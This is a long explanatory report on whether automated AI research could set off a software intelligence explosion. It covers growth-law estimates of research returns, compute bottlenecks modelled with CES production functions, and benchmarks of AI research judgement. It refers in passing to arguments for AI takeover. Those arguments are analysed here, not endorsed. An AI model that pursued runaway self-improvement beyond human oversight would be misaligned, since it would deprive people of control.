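Chan and colleagues note that for AI software, r must eventually fall below 1, even if no other cause brings it down first, because software on a given set of chips has physical and computational limits. As software approaches those limits, even a great deal of research achieves little, which in the equation means that β rises. Ord adds that progress could stop well short of the ultimate limits, for example at the best performance possible for neural networks, or for lack of suitable training data.

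The distance to the limit therefore matters more than the date when modeled growth becomes infinite. If r stays at 1.39 for five doublings and then drops below 1, software improves 32-fold in 14 months, and the pace of improvement peaks at just under four times its starting value. If r stays at 1.39 for ten doublings, software improves about a thousandfold in less than 18 months, and the pace peaks at about fifteen times its starting value. Forethought considers it very uncertain how far the first fully automated systems would be from such limits.

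### What the result assumes

The derivation assumes that AI systems do all the research. If people still do some of it, doubling the software level may not double the total effort. Suppose effort grows as A^s, where s is usually below 1 while people remain involved. The growth rate then varies as A^(λs−β), so progress accelerates only if r times s is above 1. With r at 1.39, s has to be above 0.72, so each doubling of the software level has to raise research effort by at least 65%.

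Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general version of this condition. They multiply r by the percentage rise in AI capabilities from a 1% improvement in software, and by the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% improvement in capabilities. Progress accelerates if the product is above 1. They conclude, contrary to Good, that full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion.

Full automation may not be necessary either. In one of Jones's models, growth explodes once the automated share of research tasks reaches β, so automating two-thirds of the tasks would be enough if β were two-thirds. The model assumes that a growing stock of machines can make up for a shortage of human researchers, and that this stock grows with the economy instead of staying fixed. Jones also cautions that computers, laboratory instruments and the internet have been automating parts of research for a century,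 but US growth has not accelerated.

Even with no people involved, effort might not be proportional to A. It could rise faster than A, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, so improving quality could be worth more than increasing quantity by the same proportion. It could also rise more slowly, if more efficient training produced systems only slightly better at research. Cunningham and colleagues think nobody yet understands this relationship well enough to write down its form.

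The derivation also treats λ and β as constants. Economists have tested equations of this kind mostly on technologies that improve by a few percent a year. In the 17-month example, research effort grows about 370-fold, so λ would have to stay the same far outside the range of those tests.

β could change if AI systems can improve only part of the software. Suppose that two processes each account for half the cost of training a model and that AI can make only one of them more efficient. A tenfold improvement in that process cuts the total cost to 55%, and even an infinite improvement could only halve it. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI starts to improve the other process too. Some components also have low ceilings of their own. If the code that controls a chip already achieves half of the chip's maximum speed, no amount of research can more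 than double it.

For this reason, Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion unless the form of the equation is already known. An r above 1 today is evidence of acceleration for as long as r stays above 1, but the measurement doesn't show how long that will be.

Finally, research effort is the only scarce input in the equation. Chan and colleagues leave out compute for experiments and data for training, and a shortage of either could slow progress even if r were well above 1. But the equation also holds fixed the chips that run the automated researchers, and companies would probably keep buying more. With λ = 0.7 and β = 1.0, progress fades on fixed hardware. If the compute for running researchers doubled every year, the same equation would instead settle into steady growth, with the software level doubling about every five months.

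## How fast do AI research ideas get harder to find?

Researchers can estimate r from historical data by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. If the technology's performance doubled twice while research effort doubled once, r is about 2.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) is the best-known study of this kind, though it was not about AI. It measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the research effort devoted to it, and found that this had fallen steeply in fields as different as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. Doubling the density of transistors on computer chips took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad cites this figure to argue against an intelligence explosion.

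Yet r for chips was high, at about 5. Density doubled every two years, or about 21 times over that period, while research effort grew eighteenfold, which is only about four doublings. Falling research productivity shows that β is above 0, but progress can still accelerate as long as β is below λ. If chips had designed their own successors, and a chip with twice as many transistors had done twice as much research, effort would have doubled 21 times instead of four, more than enough to make up for the growing difficulty. Forethought cites similar estimates of r, about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for graphics processors, but warns that they may be somewhat too high.

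The American economy as a whole looks very different. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used the same data as Bloom and colleagues. From 1948 to 2014, productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) grew by 1.41% a year, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an r of 0.27, close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32. A feedback loop with returns that low would fade quickly.

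Erdil and colleagues also doubt that these data can support any precise figure. Productivity and research effort rose so closely together that 66 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that λ was zero. If it was, the measured research effort had no effect on productivity, and the data can't show how much harder ideas had become to find. Since r also differs more than tenfold between chips and the wider economy, an estimate for AI has to come from data on AI or a closely related field.

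### Estimates for software

The best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues used its ratings from 2013 to 2024 to work out how much less computing it needed over time for a given playing strength. They measured research effort by the number of tests of proposed changes that the project completed each day. Their model allowed for random fluctuations and for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network. The observed history was most probable with a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48. This put r at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is too imprecise to distinguish from 1. The number of tests is also closer to a measure of experiment compute than of researchers' labour, so the result is an imperfect guide to what more researchers would achieve.

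Estimating r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input can be very misleading. The efficiency of the chess engine Stockfish grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which gives a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The ratio equals r only when a technology improves at a steady percentage rate. It is too high if progress slows over the period and too low if progress speeds up.

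For four other areas of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over a period of four to 21 years. As a measure of effort, they counted the authors who had published on each subject, according to the research database OpenAlex. They used Bayesian inference, which starts from a wide range of possible values and narrows it in the light of the data. Their starting range for r ran from 0.03 to 37, and even a single observed growth rate narrowed it considerably:

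| Area of software | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logical puzzles) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

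The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, has the weakest evidence. It uses a two-year doubling time, which Erdil and colleagues inferred from the traditional two-year doubling of hardware efficiency and a study that found algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Nobody had measured the doubling time directly. The intervals for the other three areas all include values below 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson started from these results in Forethought's March 2025 estimate and added a rough figure for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm had improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates had grown by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. They argued that the estimates for AI were too low because those estimates covered only training efficiency. Better prompting, fine-tuning and tools for finished models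 multiply the gains from training, which they thought might double r. Including new capabilities that efficiency figures leave out might double it again. Their best guess for r was between 1 and 4.

These upward adjustments are judgements, and they are valid only if the count of research effort already includes the people who produced the additional gains. Otherwise the estimate includes the extra gains but not the effort behind them. Eth and Davidson also made a large downward adjustment, because past researchers had ever more compute for their experiments and that growth would stop if hardware stayed fixed. Their final range was about 0.5 to 2.

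Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the Bayesian method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and, for the first time in this series of estimates, language models. Output was again training efficiency, and effort was the volume of research in each subfield. Ho and Whitfill describe that volume as the number of papers, while Chan and colleagues describe it as the number of authors. The central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, and the highest is for language models.

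The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two subfields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below 1, where progress would fade. Taken at face value, the estimates favour acceleration but don't establish it. The intervals are also too narrow, because they don't account for the possibility that the growth law is wrong or that publications are a poor measure of research effort.

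### Counting researchers

Publication counts are an awkward measure of research effort because ideas cross between fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which are shortcuts between the layers of a neural network. Most language models use them, and they owe a great deal to computer vision, but a count of papers on language omits the vision researchers who developed them.

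Estimates of r can change a lot depending on which researchers are counted. Suppose a technology doubles every year. If the number of researchers in its subfield grows by 50% a year, r is 1.7. If the advances really came from a wider group that grows by only 25% a year, r is 3.1. Young subfields tend to grow faster than the fields around them because they start from almost nothing, so counting only the subfield usually makes r too low.

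Other omissions make estimates of r too high. True effort has grown more than the count if unpublished research inside companies has grown faster than published research, or if AI systems do some of the research and are left out. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, which a count of authors would miss. Progress also affects effort, because promising fields attract people and money. Erdil and colleagues point out that this could bias the estimated effect of effort in either direction.

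Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. The company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. On these figures, research effort grew slightly more than threefold a year while training efficiency roughly tripled, which puts r just under 1. The measure leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also uses and which probably grew more slowly, so the true value of r may be higher.

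Cunningham and colleagues reached almost the same result in 2026. They put growth in staff, experiment compute and software efficiency at about threefold a year each, which gives an r of 1. This figure depends on how software progress is measured, and the threefold rate covers only pretraining. For all of model development, r is 1.1 at the low estimate of 3.5-fold a year and 2.1 at the high estimate of tenfold, which they take from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Leaving out improvements made after pretraining therefore biases r downward, perhaps by half.

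The estimates of about 1 also count compute as part of research effort, so they are for a case where compute keeps growing along with the other inputs. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, under one simple assumption about how labour and compute combine, holding compute fixed would cut all their estimates by two-thirds, to below 1.

### Why λ comes out above 1

The λ of 1.40 in the 17-month example is the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three subfields. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and attribute them to problems with the data.

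When growth is steady, researchers can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from the data, so the individual values depend heavily on the range they started from. Erdil and colleagues centred that range on 1 for both. They estimate λ for computer vision at 1.41, with a 90% interval from 0.29 to 6.02. In chess, tests and progress did not rise in step, so the data could be used to separate λ from β, and the estimate of λ was only 0.39.

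Overestimating λ can make the acceleration look far too fast, even if it doesn't bias r. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, combines an r of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues with a λ of 0.4, so β is 0.32. In a fully automated loop, each doubling of the software level would then take about 95% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, the pace of improvement would take more than six years to rise tenfold, compared with 17 months in the example of Chan and colleagues. Software would have to improve about three trillionfold in that time, and it would probably reach some physical limit first. An r of 1.25 is therefore compatible with an acceleration too gradual to support a takeover argument, unless automation itself makes the first doublings much faster.

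### Ideas that only work with more compute

Training compute grew rapidly during the period these estimates cover. If some of the measured software progress depended on that growth, the estimates of r are too high for a world in which hardware stays fixed. Chan and colleagues think this effect can only bias the estimates upward.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much of the progress depended on scale. An earlier study had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested changes made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design,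 compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their individual gains. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total gain at small scale stayed below a hundredfold.

Gundlach and colleagues then looked for the missing gains at larger scales. They compared the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one word at a time, with its successor, the transformer, which is the basis of today's language models. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to the compute levels of 2023 gave a factor of about 350. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training text added a factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. In total, they could account for a gain of about 3,400-fold, and these two changes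 make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

The large factors are extrapolated from small experiments. The biggest model tested had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and 2023 compute levels are about a million times those at the small end of the tests. Better tuning of the LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. The share due to scale stays above half even if the difference between the two trends is 25% larger or smaller, so the qualitative finding is more reliable than the exact figures.

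This matters for r because a single discovery can look like years of steady progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who discover nothing new and keep training the same modern design with more and more compute. Their software appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the newer design's advantage grows with scale, but it doesn't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. An estimate of r that uses the LSTM comparison therefore counts progress that came from buying chips as the result of research.

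The size of the correction is hard to determine. For models trained with very little compute, Gundlach and colleagues put progress between 2012 and 2023 at perhaps only twentyfold. Over the same period and with the same research effort, that is about 30% of the growth rate implied by 22,000-fold progress, which would reduce an r of 1.9 to about 0.6. But this is too pessimistic for a leading AI company. If its hardware stopped growing tomorrow, it would still have an enormous amount and keep the full advantage of the transformer at that scale. The right correction for such a company depends on how many further ideas its researchers could find and test without more compute.

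Cunningham and colleagues offer two interpretations. Better algorithms may help only up to a level that training compute can exploit, in which case even a large improvement would do little until more chips arrived. Or researchers may have found ideas suited to large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they or their AI successors could look for ways to use existing compute better, as many academic laboratories already do. Forethought still sees a reason for pessimism, because each increase in scale may have made new easy discoveries possible, and on fixed hardware these would run out.

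Gundlach and colleagues studied pretraining only up to 2023, which leaves out newer reinforcement learning methods. They cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models cost much more to run. They add that gains from reinforcement learning may also depend on scale.

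Progress since 2024 is harder to divide between software and scale, because outsiders have only uncertain estimates of the compute used to train recent models, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Outsiders usually attribute to software whatever improvement compute cannot explain, so if they overestimate the growth in compute, their estimates of software progress and r will be too low, and vice versa.

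### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have already learned most of what they can from the historical data, and they propose experiments instead. One would measure how much software progress comes from better training data. Historical comparisons can't separate the effects of data and algorithms well, because new data and new algorithms usually arrive together, but an experimenter can change one and hold the other fixed. If data turned out to explain most of the progress, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely. They add that this result would not rule one out, because AI systems might themselves become good at filtering data or producing new problems to learn from.

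Another experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare the improvements they find. Random allocation would remove the main flaw in the historical record, where the best-funded researchers also had the most compute and often the most promising projects. If researchers with small budgets did nearly as well, past progress would have depended less on growing compute, and historical estimates of r would need less correction.

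A third proposal would test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, researchers with fixed hardware could rely on many small experiments. This is the most expensive proposal, because a test at the scale of the leading models needs as much compute as training one of them, and few organisations outside the leading AI companies could afford it.

Those companies could improve the estimates more easily by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the compute used to train models since 2024, which would show how fast software has improved. They also ask how much each company spends on researchers, on experiments and on running AI systems that do research. With those figures, economists could replace the count of authors with a measure of the effort that went into the models.

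## Can more research thinking make up for limited computing power?

The estimates of r come from years when the number of researchers and their computing power grew together, but in a software intelligence explosion only the number of researchers would grow. Suppose that a company's 1,000 researchers share 100,000 chips for their experiments, or 100 chips each. If a million AI researchers replace them, each gets a tenth of a chip. Together they might produce ideas a thousand times as fast, but most of them would be waiting for experimental results.

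Researchers need experimental results because they can't reliably work out on paper whether a change to a model's architecture or training data will help. They have to train a model to find out. Extra thinking can save some of the compute this takes, because researchers can drop weak ideas before testing them, start with small models, and stop a run as soon as it is clearly failing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, sets out the sceptic's argument that these savings run out once experiments are as well designed as they can be. On this view, progress on fixed hardware then slows because ideas keep getting harder to find.

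### A formula for the bottleneck

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula for how much a set of inputs yields. The usual choice has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

E = [α · K^ρ + (1−α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is experiment compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and E is the research effort in the growth law. The weight α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters compared with labour. The exponent ρ reflects how easily one input replaces the other. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If σ is 2 and researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company will raise its ratio of compute to labour by 2%.

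With equal weights and both inputs set to 1, E also starts at 1. If ρ is −0.4 and labour grows tenfold, the labour term becomes 10^−0.4, or about 0.40. The average of 1 and 0.40 is 0.70, and raising that to the power 1/ρ, or −2.5, gives 2.4. Ten times the labour therefore yields 2.4 times the research effort. As labour grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and the average approaches 0.5, so E can never exceed 0.5^−2.5, or about 5.7. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes K^α · L^(1−α). With equal weights, effort then grows with the square root of labour and has no ceiling.

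| ρ | σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

If λ is 1, the pace of progress at a given software level is proportional to E, so the ceiling is also the largest possible speed-up from adding researchers.

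Self-sustaining acceleration can end long before the pace of progress gets near its ceiling. With equal weights, 1% more labour at first adds only about 0.5% to research effort. If better software multiplies the researchers but not the experiments, progress then accelerates only when r is above 2, which is higher than Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. At ρ = 0 this threshold stays at 2 as labour grows. At ρ = −0.4 it rises to 3.5 by the time labour has grown tenfold, and at ρ = −0.2 it reaches 5 after a thousandfold increase.

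### The analogy with manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes the best-known case that computing power is a bottleneck. Epoch AI had previously judged that a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not if research effort were the only input. The paper argues that research also needs data from experiments. It points out that, of the software fields Epoch AI had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each roughly three- to fourfold a year.

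Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used one for American manufacturing. The economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated the elasticity between labour and capital there at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. According to Epoch AI, complementarity that strong would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. This figure may follow from the thresholds above, since at ρ = −0.4 acceleration stops before labour has grown tenfold for any r below 3.5. Epoch AI also noted that software libraries, coding tools and laboratory equipment had already automated much of research without any dramatic acceleration. It conceded that all this evidence was of low quality and that σ for AI research might be 1 or more, but considered an explosion unlikely by default.

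Forethought reports that estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, these estimates imply a maximum speed-up of somewhere between two and a hundred times. Davidson gives several reasons not to apply these figures to AI research.

One problem is that the estimates of ρ come from situations in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two. In the formula, doubling labour raises effort by 38% at ρ = −0.4 and by 41% at ρ = 0, a difference that few data sets could detect. If labour grows a thousandfold, the two predictions differ by more than a factor of six.

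The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers and leave out the effect of having better ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Factories have no obvious equivalent of that gain, or of the way AI researchers can test an idea on a model a thousandth of the size.

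Estimates of ρ tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around an input that has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise AI research in days or weeks. He adds that AI could improve in several ways, such as through better data or better tools around a finished model, and that only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck.

These replies weaken the analogy but don't provide a value for ρ. Davidson estimates one by judging how much unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up today's progress. He finds a maximum below tenfold implausible and one below thirtyfold somewhat implausible, which leads him to a ρ between −0.2 and 0. He invites sceptics to dispute this judgement, and they could reasonably do so, since he bases it on considering what such researchers might do and on conversations with people in the field.

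Davidson also argues that within this range compute would hardly matter until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high. When labour has grown a thousandfold, the pace at ρ = −0.2 is already a third of the pace at ρ = 0, and at 100,000-fold it is a sixteenth.

Overall, he estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone increases effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year. If software otherwise improves threefold a year, that increase would normally take more than ten years, so progress would have to average over ten times today's pace. The ceiling of 5.7 would rule this out, but someone who accepts the manufacturing figure could still expect several years of progress in one year, which might be enough for some takeover arguments.

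### Running the formula backwards

A reader of Davidson's note objected that the formula gives absurd results when applied to much weaker inputs. If today's researchers had only a man with an abacus as their computer, an economist using equal weights and a ρ of −0.4 would conclude that unlimited computing power could make AI progress at most 5.7 times as fast. If one slow researcher had all of today's chips, the same calculation would imply that billions of geniuses could make progress at most 5.7 times as fast as he did, though today's companies are already far faster than he would be.

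Davidson answered that equal weights make sense only when researchers and compute are both valuable. AI companies today pay researchers very high salaries, and those researchers still ask for more compute, so neither is close to useless. In the abacus world, an extra researcher would be worth almost nothing, so nobody would choose equal weights.

The historical version of the objection is harder to dismiss. The reader estimated that since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the boom in neural networks, compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold and research labour perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousandfold. If the two inputs are balanced today and ρ is −0.4, compute must have been so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 1%. Companies should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute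 as it became cheaper, but the share grew. Davidson found this a persuasive argument against the simple formula and moved further towards values of ρ above −0.2.

He thought a different version of the formula survived, in which the scarce input is the number of experiments nearly as large as a company's biggest training runs. That number has not grown by many orders of magnitude and may have fallen, because training runs have grown so quickly. If this version is right, companies would have to keep spending more on compute just to run the same number of useful experiments, which fits their behaviour.

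The reader had another thought experiment to challenge the claim that large experiments are a bottleneck. In it, a company has OpenAI's chips, but its researchers think ten times more slowly and its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. If that company would progress about ten times more slowly, it would be a strange coincidence if a similar-sized improvement over today's researchers achieved little. Davidson considered this the best argument against such a bottleneck, though not a decisive one. A defender of the bottleneck claim could reply that the slow company has more compute than it can use, whereas real companies do not.

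It's also possible that more compute always helps, while the gain from better thinking on a given amount of compute stops at about tenfold. The CES formula can't represent this one-way cap, because it treats the two inputs symmetrically.

### Evidence from AI companies' spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute and the price of renting chips. They assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research they want to do. Under that assumption, the way the mix changed with prices shows how easily one input replaces the other.

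Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. The simpler version of the model uses the total amount of research compute. Companies responded to the lower price by buying so much more compute that the estimate of σ in this version is 2.58, far above 1. At that value, extra researchers could make up for fixed compute without limit.

The other version counts experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs. Each such experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, because training runs grew faster than the price of computing fell. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as they would if researchers could not replace large experiments. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that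 extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

The two results have opposite implications for the feedback loop. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as software improves. A constant team of humans could then produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

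Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Using the wrong fraction would do little harm if the true fraction had stayed constant. But the assumption also keeps the number of large experiments constant, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies responded to the scarcity of those experiments. The low estimate is also partly a result of the assumption, which makes research compute per employee equal to a third of training compute divided by staff numbers. Once the calculation controls for training compute, prices can explain only differences in staff numbers.

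Whitfill and Wu take the large change in the simpler version's result when they added training compute as a warning against that version. But with research compute defined this way, the result would probably have changed even if the simpler version were correct. The simpler version is also fragile because its estimate of σ fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, which is slightly below the threshold of 1 but too imprecise to distinguish from it. The estimate for large experiments stayed near or below zero in every test.

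Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest a randomised experiment like the one Ho and Whitfill proposed, but varying labour as well as compute, perhaps using AI systems as the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help to establish the weights, but they would barely distinguish one value of σ from another, because a doubling is too small a change. Asking about ten or a hundred times as many researchers would be more informative, though managers would have less experience to base an answer on.

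### Can small experiments replace large ones?

If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, the company can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality, and may also be able to run twice as many AI researchers. In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles research effort for any σ. Progress then accelerates whenever r is above 1, and the bottleneck disappears even though the hardware is fixed.

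Better algorithms don't get around the compute limit if useful experiments have to keep up with the largest training runs. Suppose that an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1% as much compute as the company's biggest model. Better algorithms make both the experiment and the biggest model more efficient, so the company can still run only as many experiments as before. It could instead stop improving its biggest model for a while and use the efficiency gains to run more experiments and more AI researchers at a fixed level of capability. Later it could use this much larger workforce to build a more capable model. Even then, training and running models might become more efficient at different rates, and with σ below 1 the slower improvement would limit the benefit of the faster one.

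In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson therefore treats whether the key algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a crux. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, and further research might improve these extrapolations.

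The transformer beat the older LSTM design even in Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments, but its advantage grew with scale. Researchers running only small experiments would have identified the better design but greatly underestimated its value. An idea that helps only in large models would be harder to find.

Whitfill and Wu represent this skill with a factor, x. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000 and the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A high but constant x doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the number of useful experiments still can't grow without more chips. But if AI researchers keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments, x rises and the number of useful experiments grows even with the same hardware.

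The past decade offers some evidence against an extreme bottleneck (σ near 0). Forethought points out that the world can run fewer experiments near the size of the largest training runs than it could a decade ago, because those runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If progress had depended strictly on such experiments, it should have slowed, but it did not. A moderate bottleneck remains possible, since more researchers could have partly compensated for having fewer large experiments.

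Some modellers propose abandoning the CES function, because it describes how inputs combine at a single moment, whereas an explosion depends on how accumulated ideas make the same inputs more productive over time. Their alternative extends Jones's growth law. In the notation used here, it can be written as:

growth rate of A = c · (A^a · K)^μ · (A^b · L)^λ / A^β

The exponent μ is the equivalent for compute of λ for labour. The exponent a describes how much more useful a given chip becomes for experiments as software improves, and b describes the same for a given AI researcher. With K and L fixed, progress accelerates if aμ + bλ is larger than β. Suppose that μ and λ are both 0.5. If the usefulness of chips and researchers rises in proportion to software quality, a and b are both 1, and progress accelerates if β is below 1. If better software doesn't make chips more useful for experiments,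 a is 0 and, with b still 1, β has to be below 0.5.

This model shows that the answer depends on b, which nobody has been able to measure. But it multiplies compute by labour, which is the same as setting σ to 1, so it rules out a ceiling by assumption. The two approaches can be combined. Whitfill and Wu had already put a CES function inside a growth law, which allows for both a ceiling and accumulating ideas.

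### Choosing experiments well

Researchers can also get more out of fixed compute by choosing better experiments. Aschenbrenner guessed that automated researchers might use compute ten times as effectively as people do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured such a gain directly.

The benchmark has eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The tasks are secret, but in a published example the model must choose the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages. The model under test designs each experiment and interprets the result. A separate AI system, the same one every time, writes and runs the code, which separates judgement from programming skill. Each attempt is given 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

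Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, who worked under the same limits and with the same AI programmer. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If a model takes 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, its compute multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost about $280 each on average, while the experts' attempts cost about $9,100.

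The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.0 months. Before that it doubled every 14 months. If a multiplier of 2.3 carried over to a whole company, it would have the same effect as 2.3 times as much experiment compute. In the example with ρ = −0.4, that would raise the ceiling on research effort from 5.7 to 13.

The quality of the final results has doubled about every 15 months throughout, without a similar acceleration. Opus 5.5's improvement over a naive solution was only 14% larger than that of the best experts. Models have become much faster at matching experts but only slightly better at surpassing them. A feedback loop needs both abilities, because each round of research has to go beyond the last.

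The three-month doubling can't continue for long in its present form. Another year would raise the multiplier to about 37, so a model would need only about 65 minutes of computing to match what an expert achieves with 40 hours. Opus 5.5 proposes about 24 experiments per attempt, averaging 1.7 hours each. To stay on the trend, its successors would have to run much shorter experiments or get the design right almost at the first attempt.

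Some evidence suggests that more research thinking could make up for limited computing power. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Opus 5.0, an earlier model, had a multiplier of 0.58 when set to reason briefly and 1.29 when set to reason at length. Forcing it to think more between experiments raised its efficiency by a further 38%, though the uncertainty interval includes no gain. Researchers can also save compute by skipping experiments whose results they can predict. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the error that random variation makes unavoidable.

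Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had new ideas. They used an AI system to classify 540 of the models' solutions, and it found none with a component missing from the existing literature. Most solutions in the more efficient attempts combined known methods. The human solutions contained no inventions either, so the result may reflect the 40-hour tasks more than a difference between people and AI. The models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from chance, and one of the leading models rarely repeated an experiment to check.

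Real research also has slower feedback and less clear goals than these tasks, where scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and the researcher always knows which number to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method in four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the model, because the experts never attempted the harder version. The benchmark doesn't test the choice of which problems to work on, and results from a single chip can't show whether a model's judgement would be as good at the scale of the largest training runs.

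When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the group behind AI 2027, the share of simulations in which better research judgement alone produces an explosion rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement in frontier research, including the choice of problems, improves as fast as performance on the eight tasks.

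The multiplier also measures the time saved on one chip, not the number of chips saved. A company that needs to run half as many experiments one after another can finish in half the time. It can't get the same benefit by running twice as many at once, because each experiment depends on what researchers learned from the last.

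## Do serial steps, training time and unautomated tasks limit the speed?

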